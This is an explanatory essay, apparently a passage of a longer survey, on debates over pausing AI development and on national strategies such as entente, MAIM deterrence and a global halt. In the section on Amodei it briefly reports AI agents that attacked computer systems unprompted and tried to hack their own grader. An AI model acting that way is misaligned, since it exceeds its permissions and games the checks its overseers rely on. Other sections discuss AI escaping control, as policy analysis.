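Others worried that a pause might never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares them to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think.

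The third main objection was that supporters had not explained what the extra time was for. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argued that the field had already had something like a pause before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general system to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, and made little progress. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* complained that supporters of a slowdown never explained why going slower would lead to more care. It made an exception for Yudkowsky, who wanted to wait until people had found ways to raise human intelligence.

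The letter's answer was shared protocols and new regulators, but the institute admitted that these would take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would build the political will for them. Yudkowsky partly agreed with the critics. He wrote that he would have supported any plan that could save the world with a six-month moratorium, but that no such plan existed.

### Karnofsky's compromise

Karnofsky took the objections seriously but did not reject a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, from October 2023, he estimated a 10 to 90 per cent chance that misaligned AI would run the world if developers built transformative AI soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on more capable models, the hardware for training them and the relevant algorithms. It might last decades, with small steps forward whenever researchers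 could show that the next step was safe.

He was less sure about campaigning for it, because a campaign might produce only a partial pause. He thought an American law against training runs above the current level would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would signal to other countries how serious the danger was. But he thought an executive order would be bad if it had no limits on hardware and the next president would probably cancel it.

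Karnofsky backed conditional commitments as a compromise. People who thought the danger was remote, or who cared most about America staying ahead, would not support stopping now, but they might agree to stop if tests showed a specific danger. A much larger coalition could form around such commitments, and governments could later turn the companies' promises into stricter law. Karnofsky also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader wondered how much this had influenced his conclusion. Anthropic's later decision to drop its promise to pause counts against the voluntary version of the plan, though Karnofsky had written that regulation would still be necessary.

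### From summits to a proposed ban

Governments mostly followed the compromise. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the pause letter, told Axios beforehand that he was hopeful the British process could slow AI down. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but did not agree to slow its development. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set their own risk limits, and hold back any model they could not keep within those limits.

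California's legislature tried to make some of this compulsory with SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it picked out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

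MIRI had stopped expecting such measures to be enough. In 2024 it put public advocacy ahead of research and asked governments to agree on a worldwide halt. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, the safety researcher Seth Herd explained this strategy, which had long baffled him. By his account, MIRI thinks doom is about 99 per cent likely and knows that its campaign will probably fail, but sees every other option as worse. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that any superintelligence made with present methods would kill everyone, even if a careful company built it first.

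In October the Future of Life Institute followed with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement has 134,015 signatures on the institute's site, about four times as many as the 2023 letter. It avoids one weakness of the letter by setting conditions for ending the ban instead of a six-month limit. But it is less immediate, because a company can train a more powerful model and deny that the model is anywhere near superintelligence.

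### What would the time be for?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explains why he now supports slowing down. He still believes the idea "made little sense back then", in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine for researchers, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

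Two developments had alarmed him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee so they could verify its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

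Amodei's essay weakens the third objection as a reason for going ahead today, but it is less convincing about 2023. Karnofsky wrote in October of that year that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and since 2021 Anthropic had given the value of studying them as a reason for its existence. Researchers would probably have learned something from more months with GPT-4, even if they would learn more from extra months with the models of 2026.

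In November Anthropic reported that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is only about a ninth of the shorter period he had said would be useful.

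Amodei (2026) was not proposing to go much further alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He wanted a law requiring risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, and setting speed limits on AI that improves itself. Eli Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. It would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

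The same group had already published a detailed plan for using the time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that America and China would license all new AI chips and move existing ones into data centres that both could inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on capabilities until, in the mid-2030s, AI matched the best human minds. They would keep the limit there for about ten years while those AIs, under guard in sealed data centres, worked on alignment.

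This answers the third objection much more fully than the 2023 letter did, and it also limits the overhang, since both countries would control the chips. The pause could not safely last forever, because the group calculates that a country that had hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips could build a decisive AI with them, though it would need more than a decade. The plan still relies on AI to do most of the alignment research, which MIRI's researchers had thought partly unsafe in 2014, but it gives people far more time to check the work.

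### Should one company stop alone?

Alexander would like both countries to stop together, but in the autumn of 2026 he attacked the idea that a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He called it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop, their employees must resign, including those who work on safety, and a country that takes alignment seriously must restrict AI even if China continues. Alexander objected that this left no plan for what to do if the race went on.

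He thought a global pause was the best outcome but probably would not happen. Much of humanity's chance of survival would then depend on his fallback, Plan C, in which careful companies reach dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Plan C would be much weaker if those companies had already stopped or had lost their safety staff.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that Alexander was right to prepare for failure and considered this Alexander's strongest point. But he disputed that the two plans conflict. He thinks moderate versions of stopping and speaking out would probably help even the fallback. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the fallback itself. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that it is much the same as openly racing for national dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves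 the good guys hurry to build something dangerous before anyone else does. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

Geoffrey Irving, the former OpenAI researcher, thought Alexander had picked the weakest version of the idea. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. The company would move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others did not follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else.

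In the middle case of Grace's game, where each player should do what the other does, it makes sense for a company to pause first and see whether its rivals follow. If they keep building, it can resume rather than be stuck with the worst result. Stopping unconditionally makes sense only if the chance of destruction is so high that building is the worse choice whatever rivals do. That is close to Yudkowsky's view, but Alexander does not share it.

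Irving also disputed that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause once others do than to get it to actually pause. To keep such a promise, executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour, which he doesn't think companies tend to do. His own plan has the same problem later, when the company has to judge whether its rivals have failed to follow. If Amodei is right that those rivals are only a few months behind, the company would not have long to decide.

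## How did competition between nations enter the plan by 2025?

The argument over whether one company should stop alone is mostly about rival companies, but from mid-2024 the rival in many people's plans was a country, usually China. Governments, especially the American one, had begun to describe AI as a race they had to win. Some people who feared superintelligence also built strategies on rivalry between states, either because they thought it was unavoidable or because they hoped to use it. The two groups shared a vocabulary, but the governments mostly did not adopt these strategies.

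### The change in government policy

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. OpenAI had first shown o1 four months earlier. DeepSeek's success led to calls in Congress to limit the use of its products, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

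Three days later Trump signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that hindered this policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

In February 2025, France and India hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. He also said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and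 the EU*). He refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", but he too wanted the next one to discuss "the need for democracies to keep the lead" (Adamson and Madhani, *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*).

On 14 February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025),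 it would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but would also assess rivals' systems and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. Both institutes therefore kept much of their testing when they dropped the word "safety" from their names. However, neither announcement mentioned people losing control of AI, the danger the field had started from.

The action plan followed on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race". Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). In his opening statement to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but it does not explain how an American superintelligence would be made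 safe, so it is not a theory of victory in the field's sense.

### A lead that could pay for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner did try to give such an account. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

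In June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024) published the essay *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to predict AI that could do any remote job by about 2027, and superintelligence about a year later. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Kannegieter (2024), who quotes this claim, thought the essay's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

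Aschenbrenner's essay argued that a "healthy lead" would be "decisive for safety". He considered alignment unsolved but solvable, and thought the most dangerous period would come when AI was rapidly improving AI. A project well ahead of its rivals could slow down at that point and put more work into alignment, while a project only weeks ahead could not. Bostrom had warned in 2014 that close races make teams skimp on safety, and Aschenbrenner's answer was to win by a wide margin. He also thought China's government would have a reason to accept a deal once it could see it was going to lose.

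Amodei put more emphasis on offering other countries a deal. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries, and build powerful AI quickly. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Support would grow until even its adversaries did better by joining. This was close to Anthropic's founding argument that careful developers should be at the frontier, but applied to countries instead of companies.

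Whether a leading project can pause for safety work and still win the race depends on the size of its lead. For example, if an American project were 12 months ahead of a Chinese one and stopped improving its models for six months to work on safety, it would still finish six months ahead. If its lead were only three months, the same pause would leave it three months behind. A project that didn't know its lead, and thought these two cases equally likely, would have an expected lead of 7.5 months. That is longer than the pause, but the project would still have a 50 per cent chance of losing the race. If spies stole its model, it might have almost no lead left. Aschenbrenner complained that the leading labs were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter".

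R1 was some evidence for the shorter lead, though OpenAI had already announced a model stronger than o1 when R1 came out. Racing to get ahead can also reduce the time people have to prepare. If the race brings dangerous AI forward by a year and the leading project then spends six months on safety, people still have six months less than they would have had without the race.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. He expected the race to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, before anyone knew how to control it. In that case, it would not matter which country came first. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presented the contest between nations as a fact, but *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism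 Forum, argues that describing AI this way helps to create the contest. The essay draws on research by Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they put national security first.

This criticism is hard to test because American officials had plenty of other reasons to see China as a rival, and R1 probably alarmed them more than any essay did. But the criticism is right about a real weakness in the plan, since a government can easily accept the part about winning and ignore the part about using the lead to work on safety.

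### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought a bid for a decisive lead would provoke an attack before it could succeed. He made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper's main target is the "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence proposed by a commission that advises Congress on China. China could watch such a project by satellite. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger, and if they kept control, China would be at their mercy. China would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and America would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

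Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists. A state could start with espionage and then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems of data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Defence would be difficult. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

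They also give a reason for wanting a stalemate. Suppose an AI can do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and a company runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if anyone runs such a process at full speed. At that pace, the three-month deficit in the earlier example would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, so a government would be even less willing to give up its lead to be cautious.

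Deterrence of this kind needs several conditions:

- Each side can tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. The threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, possibly by AI systems that check a project without revealing its secrets.
- Data centres remain vulnerable. A mere rumour of fortification could provoke an early attack, so states should agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972.
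- Both sides know in advance which actions count as an escalation, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war.
- Large data centres are far from cities.
- Chips stay out of the hands of extremists and rogue states, which might not respond to threats.

The second part of the strategy is nonproliferation. States would track advanced chips as they track uranium, for example with features that report a chip's location. They would protect model weights from theft, and AI companies would block dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. The third part, competitiveness, is closer to ordinary industrial and defence policy. America would make more of its own chips in case a conflict cut off supplies from Taiwan, adopt AI in its armed forces, and write laws to govern the behaviour of AI agents.

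In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team point out a tension between the first two parts: security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival states to see a project's progress and sabotage it. They think rivals can probably do both now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. If training came to need far fewer, a state might be able to hide a project, and the threat of sabotage would no longer deter it.

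*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, raises further doubts. Karl Mueller observes that a state often cannot tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes it hard to deter such attacks by threatening to retaliate. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. That would make it much harder to separate dangerous projects from acceptable ones.

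*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence does not have to wait for inspectors, because spies could follow the work at most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. It recommends that states prepare more cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to bombs. It also argues that no other option is better. Leaving companies alone, it says, would let terrorists obtain dangerous models, and it predicts that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. This is a reasonable case for taking deterrence seriously, but it does not show that two frightened governments would agree on which projects had gone too far.

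James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's shared assumption that AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop every missile fired in return. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons around or disconnect them from networks, and nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could survive coming second, and it would have much less reason to race or to sabotage the winner. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear deterrent might still attack.

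### MIRI's comparison of four strategies

By May 2025 there were enough of these plans for Barnett and Scher to compare four possible futures. In a *US National Project*, which they base on the writing of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. *Light-Touch* continues the present arrangement, with private companies and little regulation. *Threat of Sabotage* resembles MAIM. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries first build the means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them. Barnett and Scher judged how much of each major risk these futures involve:

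| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

They argued that the national project needs too many things to go right. America would have to keep its lead, avoid a war and solve alignment in time, then turn its advantage into control over everyone else without letting a small group seize power at home. They had seen no credible explanation of how Light-Touch could last, since governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies. They also doubted that investment in defensive technology could keep a world of freely available models safe, because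 biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt because they expect superintelligence built soon to escape control by default, and they think only a halt would give researchers the decades they might need. Governments would not have to agree on this at the outset. Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt the alignment problem should want an off switch (the treaties, institutions and chip monitoring that would make a halt possible) because it would also help against terrorism.

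The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who already favoured a halt. The low risks in the first row assume that countries have agreed on a halt and are enforcing it. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but it does not affect the ratings, even though a failed attempt could lead to one of the other three futures. They also concede that a halt is "not a complete strategy", because somebody must eventually decide how to resume.

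Their plan and MAIM have more in common than the table suggests. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought a treaty would be ineffective without the threat of force, and Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a worldwide halt included airstrikes on data centres that violated it. Barnett and Scher hope that a sabotage standoff could lead to a verified agreement. The main disagreement is over whether states should rely on the standoff until then, because Barnett and Scher think doing so carries a high risk of war.

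### The loss of neutral standing

All of these plans depend on governments listening. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought safety advocates had lost much of their ability to make them listen. His *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after Vance's speech in Paris, attributes the successes of 2023 to good timing. Politicians knew they did not understand AI and were glad to have it explained by experts, who could add their warnings. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several of these experts before he founded the safety institute and hosted the Bletchley summit.

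By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI and could easily look up which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047. Republicans associated safety with Biden's regulations. Democrats had not adopted it as a cause either, and barely objected when the new administration turned against safety. Voters said they supported safety rules but did not rank AI safety among their most important issues.

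Leicht did not think renaming "AI safety" to "AI security" would help, because people would notice if advocates asked Congress for the same things as the year before. They would have to give up some of their old demands. He also warned them against quick wins in state legislatures, because opponents would blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause. This reminded one reader of the American scientists who campaigned against nuclear tests in the 1950s. Those scientists had to support the nuclear deterrent to have any influence, and they lost their standing as neutral experts once equally qualified scientists argued against them.

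Leicht's argument fits America better than Britain, where the renamed institute continued its work. It also helps explain why plans built around national security appealed to advocates, who could offer them to a government that wanted to win against other nations.

### How far the frame held in 2026

The idea of a democratic lead in AI still had strong support outside government. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic called the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argued that no democracy, "not even the United States", could build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition should pool its land, power and capital. It also calculated that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

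American policy followed the plan less closely. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the predictions in *Situational Awareness* with later events and found them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to lock down the technology as its importance became clear, but it had instead loosened export controls and approved commercial deals. Export controls matter to almost every strategy described here. A coalition cannot keep a lead in computing power if it sells chips to its rivals, and Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to know where every advanced chip was.

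Strategists also changed their positions. Amodei at first asked only for transparency, because he thought laws written before the risks were clear might miss them. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), by June he wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models. By September he was proposing a slowdown that would eventually include authoritarian states. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence had already shown that many people rejected the race altogether.

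Trump quickly dismissed the idea of an international slowdown, and his officials attacked the effective altruism movement. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his under-secretaries called its ideology dangerous.

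These attacks support Leicht's warning. Anthropic had argued for an American-led coalition since 2024, but this did not protect the movement associated with it once Amodei asked for a slowdown. The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public, however. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Advocates have a far larger audience for their warnings than they had in 2023, though the poll does not measure how many would put the issue ahead of others when they vote.
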